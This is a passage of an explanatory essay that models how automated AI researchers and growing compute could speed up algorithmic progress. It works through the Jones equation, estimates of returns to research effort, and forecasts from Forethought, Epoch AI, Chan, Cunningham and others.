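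Running nonstop on these chips, agents using today's most capable models could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 times a 40-hour work week, so this would take about 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 57 times as many.

These numbers are much larger than the earlier ones, but they cover the whole world's new chips rather than one company's. Li and Bye also compare only hours, not how much gets done in each. Slow data center construction could also delay the chips' use. If a fifth of this compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Today's compute shortage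 could therefore turn into a glut, and labs could use their idle chips for their own research.

### How quickly the number can grow

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023. Part of the recent growth comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, Epoch AI (2026) estimates. The rest, close to 70% a year, must come from higher spending, which can keep growing only as long as buyers are willing to pay more.

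A single lab can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's explorer puts OpenAI's computing power at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. If the share used for inference had stayed the same, the October 2025 estimate of 7 million workers would have risen to about 11 million by that December. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so OpenAI can't keep quadrupling its own every year for very long. Google DeepMind had an estimated 1.58 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, and either could have run a workforce of the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's.

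The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). New chips can be far better at serving many long sessions than their arithmetic speed suggests. In a benchmark reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, while an older H200 ran 1.4.

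The gains from better software are harder to measure. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, but some of this comes from better hardware. The larger difficulty is that the estimates cover only abilities that models already have. *Compute as People* reports that the price of GPT-4-style output fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years, but a lab with a newer model has little use for many copies of GPT-4 doing research. If the lab moves all its copies to the best model each time, much of the gain goes toward making each copy more capable, and the number of copies grows more slowly than the price figures imply.

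If the workforce grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it needs to become 100 times as large is:

years = ln 100 ÷ ln *g*

A hundredfold increase takes five years at 2.5-fold growth a year, the recent rate for chip sales. It takes about 4.2 years at threefold growth, three years at 4.6-fold and two years at tenfold. With Chan and colleagues' range of price declines, it takes between eight months and a little over two years, which explains why they speak of "months or years".

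If a lab's chips and software each multiply its capacity to run AI researchers by a little more than three every year, that capacity would grow tenfold a year. Only the software gains could build on the copies' own work without waiting for new hardware.

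## How better software enlarges the workforce

Forecasts of what copyable researchers could do often conflate three effects. The research workforce may jump in size when copies first replace people. It then grows as the lab installs more chips and as the copies make the lab's software more efficient, an effect called input feedback. Only input feedback could keep research speeding up after the lab stopped hiring people and buying chips.

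The workforce jumps in size when a lab switches the compute that trained a model to running copies of it. The research organization Forethought estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this compute could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model at the time, and many millions within a few years. It thought the extra researchers might cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to a month or two. But it warned that the first AI able to do a researcher's whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

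In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use separate parameters for the initial jump in research speed when copies replace people and for the feedback from better software. This is sensible because the size of the jump is little guide to the strength of the feedback. A lab could speed up enormously at the switch and then slow down, or speed up only slightly and then accelerate for years.

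### The Jones equation

Most economists who model AI research start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. His model became popular partly because it explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. The equation is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

For AI research, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

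The exponent λ measures parallel returns. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

Rising difficulty, β, is easier to understand after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

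growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

Each doubling of efficiency divides this rate by 2^β, or 1.74 if β is 0.8. The rate falls because researchers tend to find the easier improvements first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI labs have already used up: removing duplicated text from their training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

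Growth can stay steady only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. If *g* stands for a yearly growth rate, L^λ grows at λ times g_L, while A^β grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

g_A = λ·g_L / β

In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency depends on how fast the workforce grows, not on its size. A lab with 10,000 researchers will be ahead of a lab with 1,000, but if both workforces grow equally fast, the labs will eventually improve at the same percentage rate. If the workforce stops growing, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

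This is also why the effect of a one-time jump in the workforce wears off. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every six months, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, and the lab's workforce permanently grows 100-fold overnight. Research at first goes ten times as fast. After about ten months, efficiency has risen 18-fold, compared with threefold at the old pace, but its growth rate is back to where it was before the jump and still falling. The lab has made a little over two years of normal progress in those ten months. With λ at 0.5, the threefold to sixfold speed-up that Forethought guessed at would take a workforce 9 to 36 times as large.

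### When discoveries add researchers

Now suppose that copies do all the research. The amount of research labor is the compute that the lab uses to run them, *C*, multiplied by how much labor each unit of compute yields:

L = C·A

Any remaining human researchers would add to this total, but we can leave them out if the copies do far more work than they do. Putting C·A in place of *L* in the Jones equation gives:

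dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency now has two opposite effects on further progress. It supplies more researchers, which speeds progress up to an extent set by λ, and it means that more of the easy discoveries are gone, which slows progress down to an extent set by β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement even though the lab never adds a chip. Economists usually write this condition with the ratio of the two, the returns to research effort:

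r = λ/β > 1

The condition makes sense if we compare how many researchers the lab has with how many it needs after its software doubles in efficiency. The doubling gives it exactly twice as many researchers, but it needs 2^(1/r) times as many to keep growing at the same percentage rate. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, it needs 1.68 times as many, so it has more than enough. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, it needs about three times as many, so progress slows.

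Forethought defines *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. This supplies a quantity missing from Shulman's 2008 equation, whose results depended on how the number of emulations per unit of hardware responds to accumulated research. In Shulman's model, where researchers never duplicate each other's work, growth accelerates exactly when *r* is above 1. Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. His *r* exceeds 1 in the same cases as Forethought's, but the values differ. When λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, Ord's *r* is 1.2 and Forethought's, which is λ/β, is 1.33.

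Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition in terms of two feedback loops. In the first, existing software directly affects how fast people can improve it, with a strength of 1−β. Ordinary technologies also have this loop, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors its strength is well below 1, so it can't produce acceleration by itself. The second loop runs through AI systems that do research, and its strength is λ in the simple model with full automation. Progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1, which is equivalent to λ > β.

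### Two labs with the same chips

Forethought illustrates the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take three and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Each doubling requires more papers than the last in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the number of papers required grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

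These researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1. In two hypothetical labs, researchers do duplicate some work, so λ is below 1. Both labs have fixed compute and need six months for their first doubling of efficiency. At the accelerating lab, λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. At the slowing lab, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, so each doubling takes 1.23 times as long. These values are illustrations, not estimates.

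| Doubling of efficiency | Accelerating lab (months) | Slowing lab (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 13.8 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 39.0 |
| All ten together | 35 | 182 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The accelerating lab completes them in just under three years and the slowing lab in about fifteen. But the labs would be hard to tell apart early on, because the first two doublings take 11 months at the accelerating lab and 13 at the slowing one, and efficiency can only be measured roughly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and a lab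 can pass that threshold before any acceleration is visible.

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. In Forethought's fizzling example, *r* is 0.63, almost the same as the slowing lab's 0.625, yet each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, compared with 1.23 times in the slowing lab. How sharply progress changes depends on the difference between λ and β. For a given *r*, this difference is smaller when λ is small, so heavy duplication makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual.

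If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. It would be a strange coincidence if *r* naturally had that value. Forethought suggests that people might still keep the growth rate roughly constant by putting up barriers when AI progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

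### Infinity on paper

The accelerating lab's doublings shorten by the same proportion each time, so we can add up all of them:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

The time per doubling halves after every five doublings. The first five take about 23 months, the next five under 12, and the five after that under 6. Infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months, just as infinitely many doublings of chip speed fit into 36 months in Yudkowsky's Intel scenario.

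Ord isn't sure that anybody working on these models believes the infinity will happen. The numbers become absurd even before that point. About three weeks before the 46 months are up, the lab's software would be a billion times as efficient as at the start. GPT-5 used at most 5 × 10¹⁸ operations for a day's worth of METR's tasks, so a system a billion times as efficient would need at most five billion, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second.

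Some kinds of improvement have known limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If such a program already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. As a lab approaches limits like this, *r* must fall below 1, and progress then slows. The equation also assumes that every discovery takes effect immediately, but real labs must first run experiments and train new models.

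The model is still useful for the time before it breaks down. Biologists use exponential growth to describe young populations, even though it doesn't last forever either. Ord points out that a curve heading for infinity might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. The accelerating lab reaches its thousandfold gain almost a year before the curve reaches infinity. Even if progress stopped at that point, the lab would have gone from doubling its efficiency every six months to doubling it in less than two months.

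The room for improvement beyond the first fully automated researchers therefore matters more than the infinity. Forethought sees no good reason to think the limit lies just above them. Human abilities vary widely, and the first such AI will probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. This is decent evidence that training can be done with much less computation. It is weaker evidence that running copies can be too, since GPT-5 may already need less computation than a brain on METR's tasks.

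The infinity also depends on the particular form of the Jones equation. Ord considers an alternative in which each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite. So a growth rate that rises year after year doesn't show that a lab is on a curve toward infinity.

### When the lab keeps adding chips

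Real labs don't hold their compute fixed, and for them the feedback matters even when *r* is below 1. If compute grows at a rate g_C, efficiency settles into steady growth once the extra compute offsets the slowdown that the lab would otherwise have:

g_A = λ·g_C / (β − λ)

The formula for human labor has β alone in the denominator. Here the denominator is smaller because better software supplies part of the additional labor that further progress needs. (If λ is larger than β there is no steady rate, and more chips just bring the acceleration forward.)

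With the slowing lab's values of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, a human workforce that grows 4% a year would raise efficiency by 2.5% a year. If copies did the research instead, and their compute grew 2.5-fold a year (the recent rate for sales of AI chips), compute would grow at a continuous rate of 92% a year and efficiency at about 153%, some 60 times the rate with human researchers. Efficiency would rise 4.6-fold every year, and the AI workforce, which gains from both chips and software, would grow more than elevenfold.

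Most of that 60-fold difference arises because compute in this example grows 23 times as fast as the human workforce. Feedback multiplies the result by 1/(1−*r*), which is about 2.7. If the comparison lab's human staff also grew 2.5-fold a year, as staff at the frontier labs recently has, only the factor of 2.7 would remain. The labs can't keep hiring at that rate for long, though, and the feedback factor gets much larger as *r* approaches 1, reaching 10 at *r* = 0.9. Whether *r* is just above or just below 1 may therefore make little practical difference for some years, as long as the labs keep getting more chips.

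*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and this example fits. A lab whose efficiency rises 4.6-fold a year would appear to be in an intelligence explosion, but if it stopped adding chips, each doubling of efficiency would take 23% longer than the last. Stopping would be a good test of whether progress can sustain itself, but labs have little reason to try it.

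Chip purchases may also become part of a loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues say this is self-evidently happening at AI firms already. If this loop is strong enough, it can make up for a weak software loop, so that progress accelerates even though *r* is below 1. Tadepalli leaves it out and holds chips fixed, arguing that they are unlikely to respond much over the short periods in which people fear an explosion. That seems right over months but not over several years.

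### More copies or better ones

So far *A* has meant how much research labor a unit of compute yields. That definition is enough for the formula L = C·A, but better software can raise *A* in two different ways.

If researchers find a way to run a model of a given ability with less compute, the lab can run proportionally more copies of it. If they find a more efficient way to train models, the lab can use the same training compute to make a more capable model, though it may then have no more copies than before. Forethought gives an example of each from OpenAI. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the same abilities cheaper to run, while GPT-4 could do more than GPT-3.5 but cost at least as much to run. Developers were generally much more excited about the second kind of change.

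It isn't clear how many researchers a copy of a better model is worth. Cunningham and colleagues define *A* by the compute needed for training. By one simple measure, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, *A* rose 700-fold between GPT-2's release in 2019 and 2026. Nobody knows how much this increased the research that a chip can do. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call the assumption "potentially questionable".

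We can see how much depends on it by adding one more exponent, as Tadepalli does:

L = C·A^η

If η is 1, doubling *A* doubles the workforce, as before. If η is lower, the workforce grows by less, and the condition for acceleration becomes λη > β. For the accelerating lab, η has to be above 0.75, so each doubling of *A* must make the workforce worth more than 1.68 times as many researchers. If better training yields a smaller gain, the lab's progress slows. METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop.

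The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a million-fold increase in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) might give 1,000 times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, this could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

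Counting only quantity, a million-fold gain yields 4,000 times as much thinking, which makes η about 0.6. The accelerating lab would then slow down, unless better thinking made up the difference. It might well do so, because greater capability could add more than proportionally to research labor if mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI researchers. Without them, a more capable AI would only spread the same compute over more kinds of tasks, and progress would eventually slow.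 Progress also depends on gains in capability, because the tasks that only people can do would otherwise limit it.

His solution only partly solves the problem. He counts a new model doing an old task better as a gain in efficiency, so he still treats many poor attempts at a task as a substitute for one good one. He admits this but thinks the assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It is probably reasonable for writing a routine test, where a lab can run many attempts and keep one that works, and less reasonable for choosing which idea to pursue.

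Some evidence suggests that the compute needed to run AI systems and the compute needed to train them fall at similar rates. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run image-recognition systems of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months for running and every 16 months for training. But this evidence is some years old and covers only one field, and similar growth rates don't show that an extra researcher would improve both equally. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether they would. This matters because the existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, while the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run each one.

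The usual model counts only efficiency, so Ord argues that it describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than a true intelligence explosion. In the model, AI researchers become far more numerous but no smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

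This is a fair point about intelligence, but a lab could still fall well short of the supposed lower bound. The model also assumes that copies can do all of the research, that λ stays the same no matter how many work at once, and that they never wait for an experiment.

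## How strong the loop is on present evidence

No lab has yet handed all of its research to AI copies, so nobody has seen the full loop run. Economists instead estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, from periods when people did the research. They compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort spent on it grew. If both grew at steady rates, we can rearrange the steady-growth formula for human labor to get:

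r = g_A / g_L

For example, if a field's software became 30% more efficient each year while its number of researchers grew 20% a year, *r* would be 1.5. If copies then took over the research and *r* stayed the same, progress would speed up.

### Diminishing returns outside AI

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the methods for doing this in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For one of their cases, the US economy, they used data from the 2020 study by Bloom and his co-authors. From 1948 to 2014, productivity (the part of output that extra labor and capital can't explain) grew 1.41% a year, while research effort grew 5.15% a year. That makes *r* about 0.27. At this value, an economy whose productivity has doubled needs about 13 times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

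The philosopher David Thorstad has used diminishing returns in research to argue against an intelligence explosion. If each improvement takes more research than the last, progress should also get harder for machines that improve themselves. Chan and colleagues accept that returns diminish, and they say this holds in fields from computer hardware to agriculture and drug development.

But *r* already accounts for this pattern, so the question is still whether *r* is above 1. Computer chips are a good test because chip research is a standard example of work that has become much harder. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Tom Davidson that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has come with about seven halvings in the cost of computing power. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. Forethought says these values may be too high, and they cover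 spending on equipment as well as people, but they are well above 1. Chip progress didn't run away, because better chips did only a small part of the work of designing the next ones.

Thorstad's argument is strong if AI software resembles the economy as a whole, but weak if it resembles chips. The economy-wide figure is also uncertain, because research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that Erdil and colleagues could not show a statistically significant effect of one on the other.

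### What chess shows about the method

Stockfish, a leading chess program, has unusually good records. Its developers test changes on a shared platform, so Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency by estimating how much faster a computer would have to be to produce the same improvement.

Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second is a quick way to estimate *r*, and gives about 2.4, which suggests that the loop accelerates. Erdil and colleagues used a more careful method, fitting the Jones equation to all 255 measurements of efficiency. They got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests that the loop probably slows down.

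The quick method, which divides the rate of improvement by the growth rate of research effort, overestimates *r* because it includes progress that a team of constant size would also have made. If the number of tests had stayed constant, Stockfish would have kept improving for a while, and dividing by zero growth would have made *r* infinite. The method works properly only after a field has settled into a steady rate of improvement sustained by growing effort, and a young field like AI may not have done so.

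### Estimates for AI software

Few fields have records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a number of years. To estimate research labor, they counted the people with papers on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. They started from a wide range of values for λ and β and gave more weight to those that fitted the growth figures. The table lists their doubling times and the central values of *r* that Forethought reports from the analysis.

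| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 |

All four values are above 1, but some are based on very little evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling of chip performance with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. For computer vision, the field in the table closest to modern AI systems, Forethought gives a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

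Forethought also made a rough estimate of *r* for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of around 4. The same simple division gave a result three times too high for chess, and Forethought advises particular caution with this number.

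Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

Across those intervals, progress could either slow down or accelerate. Each doubling of efficiency gives a lab twice as many AI researchers, but keeping up the pace takes about six times as many if *r* is 0.38 and only 1.24 times as many if *r* is 3.21. The language-model result is the most relevant to copyable researchers and also the most favorable to acceleration. But its interval doesn't account for the possibility that research labor was measured poorly, which would shift the whole range.

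### Tenfold speed in 17 months

Chan and colleagues applied the central estimates to a hypothetical lab that had automated all of its research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long better software now takes to double the efficiency of training. Progress is ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, because 2^(0.39 × 8.5) is 10. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine:

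4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, the lab would make as much progress in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace. The calculation is cautious in one respect, since it starts from today's speed and leaves out any jump when millions of copies first join the work.

The projection is less cautious in assuming that *r* stays constant and that nothing else limits the copies. The ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, while the longest training runs now take three months or more. The formula also reaches infinity less than two months after the tenfold mark, so the projection uses it close to the point where it stops making sense.

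The λ value of 1.40 is a bigger problem. It implies that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would make discovery 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Solomonoff expected something like this from large machines, but these figures come from human authors.

Ho and Whitfill attribute the implausible value to data that can't determine λ and β separately, and hope the ratio is still informative. Erdil and colleagues explain that when research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits equally well. In the US data, the two series are so closely correlated that 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information as three for telling the exponents apart. When each field has only a single average growth rate, the separate estimates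 of λ and β depend heavily on the researchers' prior assumptions.

This matters because the forecast's speed depends on the difference between the exponents, not only on their ratio, *r*. Halving both, to 0.70 and 0.505, keeps the ratio the same and gives λ a more believable value. Progress still speeds up, with each doubling taking 87% as long as the last, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of the 17 originally projected. It also takes 17 doublings, so the lab would have to make its software about 130,000 times as efficient, compared with around 500 times in the original projection.

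### Progress made while compute was growing

All of the AI estimates come from years when labs were adding compute quickly. A loop that runs on fixed compute would lack that growth, so past progress may be a poor guide to it.

Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments that new chips made possible. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying λ by a weight for how much labor contributes to research effort, with the rest coming from experiment compute. If labor's weight were a third, the central values of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below 1, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

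A second difficulty is that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small gains when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and co-authors that found the efficiency of basic training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

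To show how much this could matter, they consider an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute, *T*, so that better software can always stand in for more chips. Suppose that it instead follows this rule:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only while *A* is below *T*. Once *A* passes *T*, the lab has better algorithms than its chips can use, and capability stays at *T*² no matter how many discoveries the copies make. Anyone measuring progress while compute was rising fast would have missed this ceiling.

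A good reply, which Cunningham and colleagues also consider, is that human researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they knew larger scales were coming. They had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount of compute. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look, and might find many improvements that nobody has tried. We can't tell from the historical record how much improvement is available this way.

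Counting authors causes errors in both directions. Language models use ideas from computer vision, so a count of people who publish on language leaves out some of those responsible for the progress. The omission changes *r* only if the missing group grew at a different rate from the group counted. If it grew more slowly, total research effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and the true *r* is higher. The count also gives a student's first paper the same weight as the work of a leading researcher.

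Using the staff of frontier labs instead shows how sensitive the result is. Their headcount grew two- to threefold a year, while training efficiency roughly tripled. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an *r* of 1 if staff tripled and about 1.6 (ln 3 ÷ ln 2) if staff doubled. Uncertainty about how fast a few companies hired is enough to leave open whether the loop accelerates, even before we allow for experiments.

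Other omissions suggest that estimates of *r* are too low. Most cover only the main phase of training, leaving out later refinements such as fine-tuning a model for particular tasks or giving it better tools, and they don't fully count new abilities. Forethought judged that correcting each omission could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and its best guess was 1 to 4. It then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because compute would be fixed. These corrections are informed guesses, and they are much larger than the distance between most of the central estimates and 1.

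### Odds for a lab with full automation

Davidson and Houlden turned this uncertainty into probabilities. In their scenario, a lab replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, and adds no more compute. They drew thousands of combinations from ranges for three quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
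| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for further efficiency gains | 10⁶-fold to 10¹⁶-fold | about 10¹⁰-fold |

In the model, *r* falls as software approaches its limit, so progress never becomes infinite. The model gives a probability of about 60% that the lab would make at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% that it would make at least ten. For the same amounts of progress in four months, the probabilities are about 40% and 10%.

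A "year of progress" includes the gains labs have recently made from additional compute, which Davidson and Houlden assume are half of the total. The lab in their scenario gets no new chips, so it needs six years of software progress to achieve three years of AI progress. At the median initial speed-up of eight times, it would do this within a year even if the pace never rose again. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial jump. The estimate for ten years of progress depends more on the loop, because the lab then needs 20 years of software progress and the median jump alone would produce only eight in a year.

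They also put the chance that progress accelerates after the jump at about 60%. That number follows from their range for *r*, because they treat equal proportional steps within it as equally likely, and 58% of those steps lie above 1. It expresses their judgment, and they describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Progress could be fast for some time even if *r* is below 1. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7 and the initial jump has cut the doubling time to one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

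These odds all assume that AI can already do all of the research. Forecasts that include the chance of reaching that point have been lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from August 2025 that asked whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave it 8%. AI has taken over research work quickly since then, so they might well give higher odds today.

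### The loop in today's labs

People still do part of the research, so the loop in a real lab is weaker than it would be with full automation. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's current strength by tracing one cycle, in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI leads to more research, and that research improves the software.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines results from many tests of AI models. One point is a small step, such as the improvement from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

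Across past models, each doubling of training compute has come with a rise of about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. For the last step, they divide growth rates as before, but count both labor and experiment compute as research effort. Efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. At that value, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort for progress to keep its pace.

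The acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if the 4.5 points that come with a doubling of efficiency more than double research effort. This requires each point to raise research effort by more than about 15% (a continuous rate of 1 ÷ 6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point has added to productivity since coding agents arrived. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about half. Reaching the threshold would require research effort to double, which means AI would have had to make research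 nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also describes the work people do, which is only part of what goes into research. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point added only about 4%. Also, the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not the model used to measure the 16 points.

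Given these problems, 9% looks like a generous estimate of the average, but the current figure may be higher than the average. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to keep rising as AI takes on more of the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of the same calculation for this, so it isn't independent support.

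The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. It rests on an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Ho of a tenfold yearly improvement when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. The loop would then be strong enough to sustain itself at the 9% rate. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again, so we can't tell from the present data whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

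Another of their formulas gives a check that doesn't rely on staff reports of their own productivity. It treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies. Older estimates of the tradeoff between training and inference compute imply that one point on the index is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If a lab divides its research budget sensibly, this gain raises total research effort only in proportion to the share of the budget spent on running copies.

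If a lab spent a fifth of its research budget on running copies, a point would add 3% to 6%. Reaching 15% would take about half the budget if a point yields 30% more copies. If a point yields only 15% more, even the entire budget would fall just short. On these figures, a lab that still spends most of its research money on staff and experiments is some way from the 15% threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1% at the start of that period. OpenAI hasn't said how high it is now.

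## Whether a million copies can work at once

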